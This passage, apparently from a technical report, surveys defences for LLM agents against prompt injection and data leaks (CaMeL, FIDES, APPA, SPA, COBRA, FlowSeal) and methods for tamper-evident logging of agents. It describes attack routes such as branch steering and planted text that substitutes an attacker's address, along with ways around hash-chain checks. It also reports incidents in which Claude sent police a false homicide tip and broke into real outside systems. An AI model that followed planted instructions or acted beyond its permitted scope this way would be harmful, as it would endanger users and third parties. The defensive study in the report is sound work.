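recipients ⊆ R

Applied to the whole email, the integrity check would block the shop's task, because the delivery date comes from an untrusted page. A policy can therefore treat the parts of a call separately. The decision to send and the recipient must be trusted, but the message may contain untrusted text. This policy gives the following results:

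| Attempted send | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date to the customer, at the address on her record | Allowed | The recipient is trusted and may read everything in the email |
| Her record to an address from the supplier's page | Blocked | The recipient is untrusted and isn't a permitted reader |
| Delivery date to an address from the supplier's page | Blocked | The recipient is untrusted |
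| Another customer's record to this customer | Blocked | She isn't a permitted reader |
| A web request whose address contains her details | Blocked | The website's owner isn't a permitted reader |

Only the integrity check stops the delivery date from going to a stranger, because the date is public. The mix-up between customers could result from an ordinary mistake by the model, and only the confidentiality check stops it. The table leaves out the email service, which the shop would have to count as a permitted reader. EchoLeak sent data out through an image's address, so a label check would have blocked it only if the check also covered images that the application loads automatically.

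### Why one model isn't enough

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its answer. It is safest to assume that all of them did, so the answer gets the combined label of the whole context. Once the support agent has read the supplier's page, every tool call it writes is labeled untrusted, and the software blocks the email even if the model chose the right customer and date.

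Costa and colleagues tested label checks on AgentDojo with an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. The checks stopped every attack, but they reduced the share of tasks the agent completed involving the chat service Slack from 93.3% to 20.0%.

### Two models with different access

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The software saves the quarantined model's answer under a name, and the privileged model can use that name in a tool call without reading the answer itself.

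This "dual-model" design prevents planted text from choosing the tools, but the text can still change the values passed to them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found in his proposal. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks for the address, but planted text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

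### CaMeL

The same researchers built a system to fix this flaw. CaMeL, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the two models and adds labels:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the agent reads any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that contains no model, runs the program one step at a time.
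3. When a step needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and derived values inherit the restrictions. The researchers call these tags "capabilities", although they differ from Hardy's, which carry the right to use a file.
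5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with that tool's policy. If the call fails the check, the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

For the support agent, the program might be:

```
page = fetch(supplier_page)
date = ask_quarantined_model("delivery date", page)
customer = look_up(order_number)
send_email(customer.address, date)
```

Planted text on the page can change `date`, but it can't add a line to the program or alter `customer.address`. In the example of Bob's document, the address comes from the meeting notes, so the interpreter would ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. The support agent's four steps never change, so a programmer could write this program once and use a model only to find the date. CaMeL is more useful when employees make requests that no programmer foresaw.

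The researchers report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) cite 67% for CaMeL, the figure from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

The design also helps with privacy, because the company that provides the privileged model receives the user's request but none of the tools' results. The quarantined model does a simpler task, so it can be smaller and may run on the user's own computer. The shop could then use a commercial model for planning without sending it any customer's record.

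Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on more AI. He objects to training and filters because an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that a 99% reliable detector misses. But the CaMeL researchers say that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, and frequent approval requests bring back approval fatigue.

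Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, including a malicious prompt that someone has persuaded them to paste in. They also note that a program can leak information without sending it. For example, if the agent requests a web page once for each order on a private list, the page's owner can count the orders. Their proposed fixes rest largely on unpublished internal tests, but this kind of leak is a real problem, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge it in their own system. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that moves directly through tool calls, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. Preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

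### FIDES

CaMeL writes the whole program in advance, while FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other data stays visible. The context keeps its label, so the agent can still take actions that require trusted input.

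When the planning model needs to know something about the hidden data, it can ask a quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. FIDES adds the type of answer to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries at most one bit, while rejecting untrusted text. For example, the support agent could ask whether the supplier's page gives a delivery date and use the answer to choose between two standard emails. The page's author could influence which email the customer receives but not its wording.

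The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the lost usefulness in three areas. It did worse in travel, where the policies already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled the variables better. With label checks on, FIDES beat the ordinary agent by an average of 16 percentage points with o1 and 8 with GPT-4o.

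By the researchers' count, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none once FIDES enforced its policies. The zero is partly due to the test setup, because they labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could come through a mislabelled field. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers reviewed and dismissed them. They also didn't count attacks that changed the wording of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything, though a shop might still care about false wording in an email to a customer.

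### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-dependent* if the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent finds. Summarising three emails and sending the summary to a colleague takes the same calls whatever the emails say, but the calls needed to work through a to-do list depend on what is on the list. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

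A limited answer is enough for simple cases, such as creating a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. It doesn't help when the agent has to take its steps from the document. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of the resulting actions, as its designers intended. Labels don't solve the README problem either, because they can't separate the steps the user needs from any that an attacker added.

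Hiding data can also make an agent act on too little information. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, so the agent judged a transaction suspicious based only on its large amount. AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

### APPA and blocked calls

A blocked agent needs some way to continue. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because the context is too untrusted or too secret, no amount of further reading will make it acceptable. Their system APPA, published in July 2026, responds to a blocked call with a list of the permitted ways forward. Depending on why the call failed, these can include:

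- asking an authority, such as a manager or a fixed rule, to approve that exact call once
- running the data through an approved program that, for example, removes personal details
- completing a required earlier step, such as logging a clearance
- moving the risky reading into a separate branch

The branch starts with a copy of the main agent's context and label. It reads the untrusted page and returns its findings in a format the main agent fixed beforehand. The software then discards everything else the branch read or wrote. The format allows a yes or no, a number within limits, or a choice from a list, but no free text. A hijacked branch could still return a false date, so the shop has to decide whether to trust the returned value.

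APPA also works out how a call would change the label before the call runs. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in a single step, because a check of the current context would find nothing secret yet and allow the call. APPA first adds the file's declared label, then blocks the call if the recipient isn't allowed to read the file. A company can introduce APPA gradually, because it marks the results of unlabelled tools as "unknown" and blocks a call over a missing label only when a check needs that label and nothing can supply it.

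The researchers tested APPA on two benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Half the runs used a prompt that encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in documents.

| Benchmark | Runs with APPA | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without restrictions | Attacks that succeeded without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
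| AgentThreatBench | 720 | 64.2–76.7% | 0 | 83–98% | 12–67% |
| Bench-Corp | 600 | 87–91% | 0 | 88–93% | 30–38% |

The ranges cover the different models and prompts. On AgentThreatBench, an existing public benchmark, APPA's restrictions made agents considerably less useful, although some of the missed tasks were correct answers that lacked an exact phrase the scoring required. The restrictions reduced usefulness very little on Bench-Corp, but the researchers designed that benchmark together with APPA to exercise its features. APPA's branches and list of remedies clearly help agents complete tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in either case.

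### How much do 1,320 runs without a successful attack prove?

APPA's two benchmarks together give 1,320 protected runs with no successful attack. The true rate could still be above zero. If each run had the same independent chance *p* of a successful attack, the highest rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)¹³²⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.23%. Wilson's method, which Rahman and Kim used, gives a slightly higher limit of 0.29% because it allows for error in both directions.

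The runs weren't independent, however, because they repeated the same 44 task designs 30 times each (three models, two prompts and five repetitions). If each design always gave the same result, the study would contain only 44 separate tests, and the same calculation would give a limit of 6.6%. A realistic limit is between 0.23% and 6.6%.

Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the benchmarks. The attack texts were fixed, whereas a real attacker could study APPA and revise them. Kravchenko and colleagues' proofs provide some assurance that testing can't, because they cover anything the model might read. As long as the policies and the surrounding code are correct, the model can't forge an approval or widen anyone's authority.

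### SPA and saved results

Saved results have to keep their labels between sessions. In *SPA*, published in August 2026, Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number and a malicious instruction. If the planning model reads the saved invoice on Tuesday, it may follow the instruction. Even if it never reads the invoice, its plan may send the money to the attacker's account.

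SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. The planning model sees only the description, which gives the result's format, its purpose and the request that produced it. The model writes one complete plan for each request, and the software checks the labels of every step before running any step. The invoice keeps its original label when a step retrieves it, so the software can reject a payment to an untrusted account number.

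SPA also labels the decisions in a plan. Suppose the support agent's plan is to refund a customer if the supplier's page says the part is no longer available. The refund's amount and recipient are trusted, but the decision to pay it depends on the page. SPA therefore combines the labels of a step's inputs with the label of the decision that led to it:

λ(step) = λ(decision) ⊔ λ(input₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(inputₙ)

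Here λ is a value's label, and ⊔ combines labels by the same rule as before. The refund step is untrusted, so the software rejects the plan if refunds require trusted input.

Girrens and Wang used the small model GPT-5.4-nano to test SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on a version that split each task into two to five linked requests.

| Test | Tasks completed, no label checks | Tasks completed, label checks | Attack success, no label checks | Attack success, label checks |
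|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding saved values from the planner did little to impair the agent's memory. With label checks on, the agent retrieved the right earlier result for later requests 89.9% of the time when one was available. But the checks also stopped about half of the single-request runs, typically because the plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input.

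The checks prevented very few attacks because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. The test was also easy. Girrens and Wang say that the standard AgentDojo attack hardly tests delayed attacks through memory. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their study partly because newer models resist its attacks without added defences. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 unprotected runs, while GPT-4o had followed 31%. The absence of successful attacks on AgentDojo with a 2026 model is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

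SPA has an optional mode in which the planning model never reads the installed tools' descriptions, so a malicious description can't influence the plan. The model first describes the tools it needs, and the software looks for installed tools that match. That matching failed in about three quarters of the runs.

### Leaks without planted instructions

Labels may be more useful for protecting private data from people who simply ask for it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that talk to outsiders, using requests that contained no injected instructions and didn't look like requests for private information. An existing defence told the model to check for consent before sharing anything, but the model still leaked 43.8–75.6% of the private items because it often didn't recognise that the rule applied.

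The researchers' own system, FlowSeal, labels each private record with its owner and checks every write or share outside the model's conversation. It leaked 0–3.3% of the items across their tests and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence. FlowSeal still relies partly on a model's judgment, because a paraphrase can reveal a secret without repeating any of its words. A separate model call compares outgoing text with the protected records. That call never includes the outsider's conversation, so the outsider has much less chance to influence it.

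### Agents that operate a screen

The support agent's tools have clear purposes, such as sending an email. An agent that works through a computer's screen has only clicks and keystrokes. It is hard to write a policy for each action, because the same click may close a pop-up or confirm a payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it writes a plan with a branch for each situation it can predict. A quarantined model reads the screen and reports details such as whether a login page is open, and the software follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

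The paper says that the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing 62 of 109 tasks, where a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the agent completed 31 tasks, or 28.4%. Several attempts may be acceptable for formatting a document, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

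Planted text can't add an action to the plan, but an attacker can still influence which branch the software follows. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can mislead the quarantined model so that the agent clicks through to another site. The researchers tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check on the first, but attacks got past both. They tested the system without CaMeL's data policies, so the results show the risk that remains when only the plan is secure.

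*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) presents COBRA, a system that checks data without having to interpret clicks. It inspects the web requests and tool calls that the clicks produce. For each branch, the planning model lists in advance which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. Steering attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against the earlier design and in none of 199 against COBRA.

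COBRA needs a detailed description of what each website can do. Without one, it can only limit which sites the agent contacts. In a separate benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded when COBRA lacked these descriptions, and none succeeded when it had them. COBRA also makes the agent less able to react to surprises. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% under COBRA, with up to five attempts at each task.

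### Wrong labels and false values

These systems enforce labels reliably, but someone has to supply the correct labels. FIDES can use an email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it, but the recipients may have shared it more widely. Zingrillo and colleagues checked 30 sets of rules that COBRA's planning model had written and found that one set blocked a permitted action and another allowed a forbidden one.

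A gap in a policy can matter more than a system's design. Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with two setups they built from FIDES's methods. One setup didn't check information that passed from the agent's memory to the user, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded when the prompt encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions. In a separate test, both setups blocked all 30 forbidden deliveries but also all 30 permitted ones, because their policies didn't link each record to the people entitled to receive it. APPA also blocked the forbidden deliveries, but it completed 24 of the permitted ones. These results mostly reflect the researchers' policies, so they provide little evidence of how well FIDES would perform with better ones.

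All these designs also assume that no router has altered the plan on its way from the model provider.

A correct label doesn't make a value true, so a false delivery date from the supplier's page would still reach the customer. A malicious tool can also misuse a call that passes every check. In 13 of 1,223 cases from a benchmark of malicious tools, COBRA couldn't distinguish the harmful call from the legitimate one because the calls were identical and only the tool's hidden behaviour differed.

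Some tasks need to use an untrusted value, such as the account number on a supplier's invoice, in a sensitive place. The shop then needs a step that raises the value's trust level, for instance by comparing the number with a list of accounts that staff have verified. Costa and colleagues also mention trusting a document once an injection detector has cleared it, but they warn that this weakens the guarantee because detectors make mistakes.

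An agent can also get a trusted value by asking the user, but the result depends on how the user answers. Zingrillo and colleagues gave COBRA 11 tasks in which the request left out a necessary value, such as a delivery address. When a simulated user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of them. When the user told it to use the value already on file, it stopped safely every time instead of completing the task. An employee would probably find that frustrating, because "use the address on file" is a reasonable answer.

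### Use in products

There is little published evidence about how these methods perform in everyday use. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, documents FIDES's labels, hidden variables and quarantined model, and Kravchenko and colleagues used it for their comparison. Developers can therefore adopt the method without building it from scratch, but this doesn't show how many have. Shim and colleagues came closer to normal working conditions by running FlowSeal on an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion services. For one type of attack, leakage was 34.7% under an existing defence and zero under FlowSeal, though the researchers staged the attacks themselves. None of these studies measures how much work it would take a company's staff to keep the labels and policies up to date.

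## What should an agent's logs record, and what can they prove?

Labels and policies can be wrong, so some harmful calls will get through. If the support agent emails a customer's details to a stranger, the shop has to find out how the stranger's address got into the call, whether other customers' details were also sent to the wrong people, and what to fix. Truong-Le and colleagues class logs as a recovery control, along with revoking credentials and notifying the people affected.

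### What to record at each handoff

A basic log might show only that the agent called the email tool at 09:14. An investigator needs more from each entry:

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time and task number | The order of events, and which entries belong to the same job |
| User, agent and model version | Who asked for the task, and which software handled it |
| Tool and version of its definition | Whether a supplier had changed the tool |
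| Arguments | Who received what |
| Result | What the model read before its next step |
| Source of each value | Whether an address came from the customer's record or from a stranger's text |
| Permission | Which credential allowed the call |
| Approval | Who approved it, and for which values |

Developers can easily leave the arguments out of a log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log with only these fields would show that the agent sent an email, but not to whom. Zhao also wants each entry to include a correlation identifier, a number that lets the shop match the agent's entry for an email with the email service's own.

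A confirmation logged by the agent's interface is weaker evidence of approval than a grant that a separate authorisation server issues for a particular recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that something registered a click under a person's account, and the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome could have produced the same entry. Neither record shows whether the person understood the request.

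The log should also record the memories and tool definitions in the context, because either could contain planted text. To avoid storing the same text again at every step, the software can save each piece once and list which pieces each request contained.

### Tracing a wrong address

Here is an invented log of one task, in which the customer's details went to the wrong person:

| No. | Time | Event | Values | Source of the values | Permission and approval |
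|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Request from employee E27, task T-88 | Order 5512 | Employee | Employee's login |
| 2 | 09:14:04 | Page fetch, tool version 3.1 | Page text, saved as P-301 | Supplier's site | Web access, read only |
| 3 | 09:14:06 | Customer lookup, version 1.8 | anna@example.com | Database, using the order number in entry 1 | One record, read only |
| 4 | 09:14:09 | Note saved, version 1.2 | Supplier late, 12 June | P-301 | Write access to notes |
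| 5 | 09:14:12 | Call to email tool, version 2.0 | To: service@example.net | Address found in P-301 | May send email; no approval |
| 6 | 09:14:13 | Delivery | To: service@example.net | Email service's own log | None |

An investigator would start with entry 6, the delivery to the wrong address. Entry 5 contains the same address, so the email service didn't change it. Entry 3 contains the right address, so the lookup worked. The wrong address also appears in the saved page, so the supplier's page is the likely origin. The shop can ask the supplier who edited that page before 09:14.

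The match isn't conclusive, because a router could have copied the address from the context into the model's tool call. If the saved page hadn't contained the address, the investigator would have searched the memories and tool descriptions next.

The agent's software can fill in the source column by searching earlier results for each value. That works for an address, which the model copies exactly, but not for a paraphrase. Systems such as CaMeL track sources as they run, so their logs can include the source without a search. The shop also needs to keep the page itself, because a fingerprint is only useful for checking a copy, and by the time anyone investigates, the supplier may have changed the page and kept no copy.

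### Hash chains

An intruder who can edit the log could delete entry 5 or put the right address in it. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. The software calculates a value for each entry from the entry itself and the previous value:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ entryᵢ)

H is the same kind of hash function that fingerprints a tool definition. Each value depends on all the earlier entries, so changing entry 5 changes h₅ and every value after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, also numbers its entries. It verifies the log by recalculating the chain from the start and reporting the first break, which may be a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry or an altered entry.

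But the calculation requires no secret, so an intruder who controls the log can change entry 5, recalculate h₅ and h₆, and leave a chain that passes every check. Signing the entries doesn't help if the intruder can also use the signing key. The shop therefore has to copy the latest value to a place that neither the agent nor its administrators can alter, such as storage that can't be overwritten or another company's server. If the shop saved h₆ there before the intrusion, the final value of the rewritten chain won't match the saved one.

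Entries made since the last copy have no such protection, so if the shop copies the value once an hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of entries. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests copying the value after every privileged action in high-risk settings and once per mission in a simulator. It also matters who holds the copy, because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

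### A faithful record of the wrong response

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the software logged everything. If a router has replaced the customer's address in a tool call, the agent's software logs the call as received and adds it to the chain. The log will pass every later check even though it contains the wrong address.

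The software that writes the log can also falsify it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a coding agent's software to leave the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and to add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the software's own hash-chain check. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

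Records can have gaps even if nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and asks the model to make only one. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so the record looks complete. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Dai and colleagues solve this with a second log, which a separate process keeps out of the agent's reach. One part sits between the agent and the model and saves every request and reply. The other records which programs the agent starts and which files change. Software then compares the two logs. Anything missing from the agent's log was omitted, and anything that appears only there was invented or changed.

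In the fairest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs, and the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, or on 56 more from two other agents. By Wilson's method, zero false alarms in 140 records is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%. The rate depends heavily on the rules. In an earlier test, 37 of 115 clean records triggered alarms until the researchers added exceptions for text that the agents legitimately write themselves. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a busy support agent might need more exceptions.

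The second log, which records model traffic, can be wrong in the same way as the first. In 14 runs, the researchers' software was set to change any failed test result into a pass before it reached the model or the agent's record, so both logs contained the false result. The separate log of programs recorded the test's actual exit code, a number that indicates whether it failed, and revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. For the shop, the email service's delivery log can serve as a similar check.

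The provider's own copy of a response can expose a router's changes, because a rewritten tool call would make that copy differ from the second log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the second log byte for byte. But a provider that follows a zero-data-retention promise has no copy to retrieve. Signed responses would avoid this conflict, because the shop could keep the proof in its own log.

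### Showing that nothing else leaked

One delivery record is enough to show that the agent leaked Anna's details. Showing that it leaked nobody else's is much harder. Zhao explains why using the example of a hypothetical company that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company.

To make the claim testable, the company must name the exact policy, the emails and dates it covers, the records needed to check it, and who writes each record. A single email without an approval contradicts the claim, provided the log of approvals is complete. The records support the claim only if they cover every email and show that each one complied. Otherwise, an auditor can't decide whether the claim is true, and names the missing record.

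An agent's own log is never enough to show that every email the agent sent in a given month was approved. If the agent sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log, the log would be the same as if that email had never been sent, so no method of reading it could distinguish the two cases. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they stay valid when an entry was never written.

In one of Zhao's examples, a signed log lists three emails while the company's mail gateway shows four. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the records can't establish whether the agent sent only three. Zhao invented these records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on real ones. It is still sound advice to send all the agent's email through one gateway that it can't bypass, give the agent its own account, and have the gateway keep a log.

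### Searching the logs for attacks

Logs are useful for explaining a known fault. Dai and colleagues asked three language models what had gone wrong in each coding run. The models identified the fault in 74–91% of runs when they had the agent's record, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code.

They were much worse at noticing that a record was false. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and kept only alterations that another model couldn't spot by comparing the two versions. Each reader then judged the original and the altered copy separately:

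| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Even Claude's 5% false-alarm rate is high if tampering is rare. If one record in a hundred were altered, Claude would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one. The models also overrated their evidence. The share of their quotations that they labelled as independently supported was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that qualified under the researchers' rules.

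Software can look for suspicious sequences instead, but Leong's pattern, a memory read followed by an outgoing message, also appeared in many harmless sessions. A rule based on where data came from can be more selective. In the shop's log, the rule "the recipient's address came from a web page" matches entry 5 and would rarely match a legitimate task.

Broader source rules don't have this advantage. SPA's label checks stopped about half of ordinary single-request runs, and the same rules would go off just as often if used as alarms. The shop would do better to start with a few values that should never come from outside, such as recipients and bank accounts.

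### Canary tokens

A canary token is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so its use can reveal a leak that the agent's logs miss. The shop could add a fictitious customer whose order no employee would ask about, with an email address that appears only in that record. A lookup of that customer would suggest that something had hijacked the agent, and a message to the address would suggest that the data had already leaked.

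The shop can plant a different token at each handoff:

1. It creates separate fake addresses or keys for the database, the memory store, the prompts it sends to the model provider and the log itself.
2. It notes where and when it planted each one.
3. A server outside the agent's reach watches for messages to the addresses and attempts to use the keys.
4. When one of them is used, the shop looks up where it came from and replaces the real secrets stored in the same place.

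For prompts that pass through several companies, the shop would also have to compare routes, as the Dragos team did.

Tokens only catch a thief who takes one and uses it. Suppose the shop plants *k* fake customers, a thief copies a random fraction *f* of the customer list, and then writes to each copied address with probability *u*. The chance of at least one alert is

P = 1 − (1 − fu)ᵏ

With 20 fake customers in the list, a thief who copies a tenth of it and writes to half of those addresses would trigger an alert about 64% of the time. Fake customers also give no warning when a hostile page exposes one real customer per task, because the agent never touches the fake records.

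False alarms are probably less common than with sequence rules, but a backup or a test may read a fake record.

### A second store of secrets

A log detailed enough to trace Anna's address also contains the address itself. Over a year, it may accumulate details of most of the shop's customers, along with employees' requests and any passwords accidentally included in the context. Someone who breaks into the log can get this data without attacking the database. The thief at Together AI, for example, searched stored prompts for credentials.

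The shop can redact sensitive values before it saves them. If the software replaces each address with a fingerprint, an investigator can still tell that the address in entry 5 differs from the one in entry 3. The software should compute each fingerprint by hashing the address with a secret key, and keep the key outside the log. With an ordinary hash, anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash them all and look for a match. But the investigator then can't tell who received the email without asking the email service, and redaction can also remove the planted text that would have explained the attack.

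Encrypted logs keep the full values but limit who can read them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents that run long tasks, encrypts the contents of each event by default and lets the shop disclose individual events. An auditor could check the email to the wrong address without reading other customers' messages. If the shop loses the key, it can no longer read the evidence. Access limits also slow an investigation, since staff may need permission to open each record while data is still leaking.

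Short retention reduces what a thief can steal, but deleting old entries would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from fingerprints of the contents instead of the encrypted contents. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted contents, keeps the rest of each entry and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, so the shop can prove that a call took place and whether the software allowed it, but can no longer read the supplier's page or search for where the address came from.

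### Two late discoveries

How long logs need to be kept depends on how long an incident can go unnoticed. Two cases at Anthropic in 2026 took months to discover. In both, the agent acted on systems outside the company, though no attacker was involved.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among several cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The model had been asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions ruled out logins, purchases and personal data but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude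 wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Those records were an independent second log that confirmed both the tip and its limited effect. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

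The second case took even longer. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found that set in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

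Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's judgment. Anthropic already had the January transcript but had left it out of its earlier search. If it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it might never have discovered the incident.

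Checking actions as they happen would shorten such delays. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This classifier might have stopped the break-ins, but probably not the false tip, because web access was expected in that task.

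### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. This duty doesn't apply yet. Zhao cites a July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, that sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that answers questions about spare parts probably won't count as high-risk.

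The article requires systems to be capable of logging, but it doesn't specify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim or who should write them. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident if the company had deleted its transcripts at that point. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the most serious cases.

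If the shop operates in the UK and its agent sends a customer's details to a stranger, data protection law already requires the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop must also tell the customer without undue delay if the risk to her is high. The 72 hours start when the shop discovers the breach, so a shop that takes seven months to notice a leak can still report it on time.
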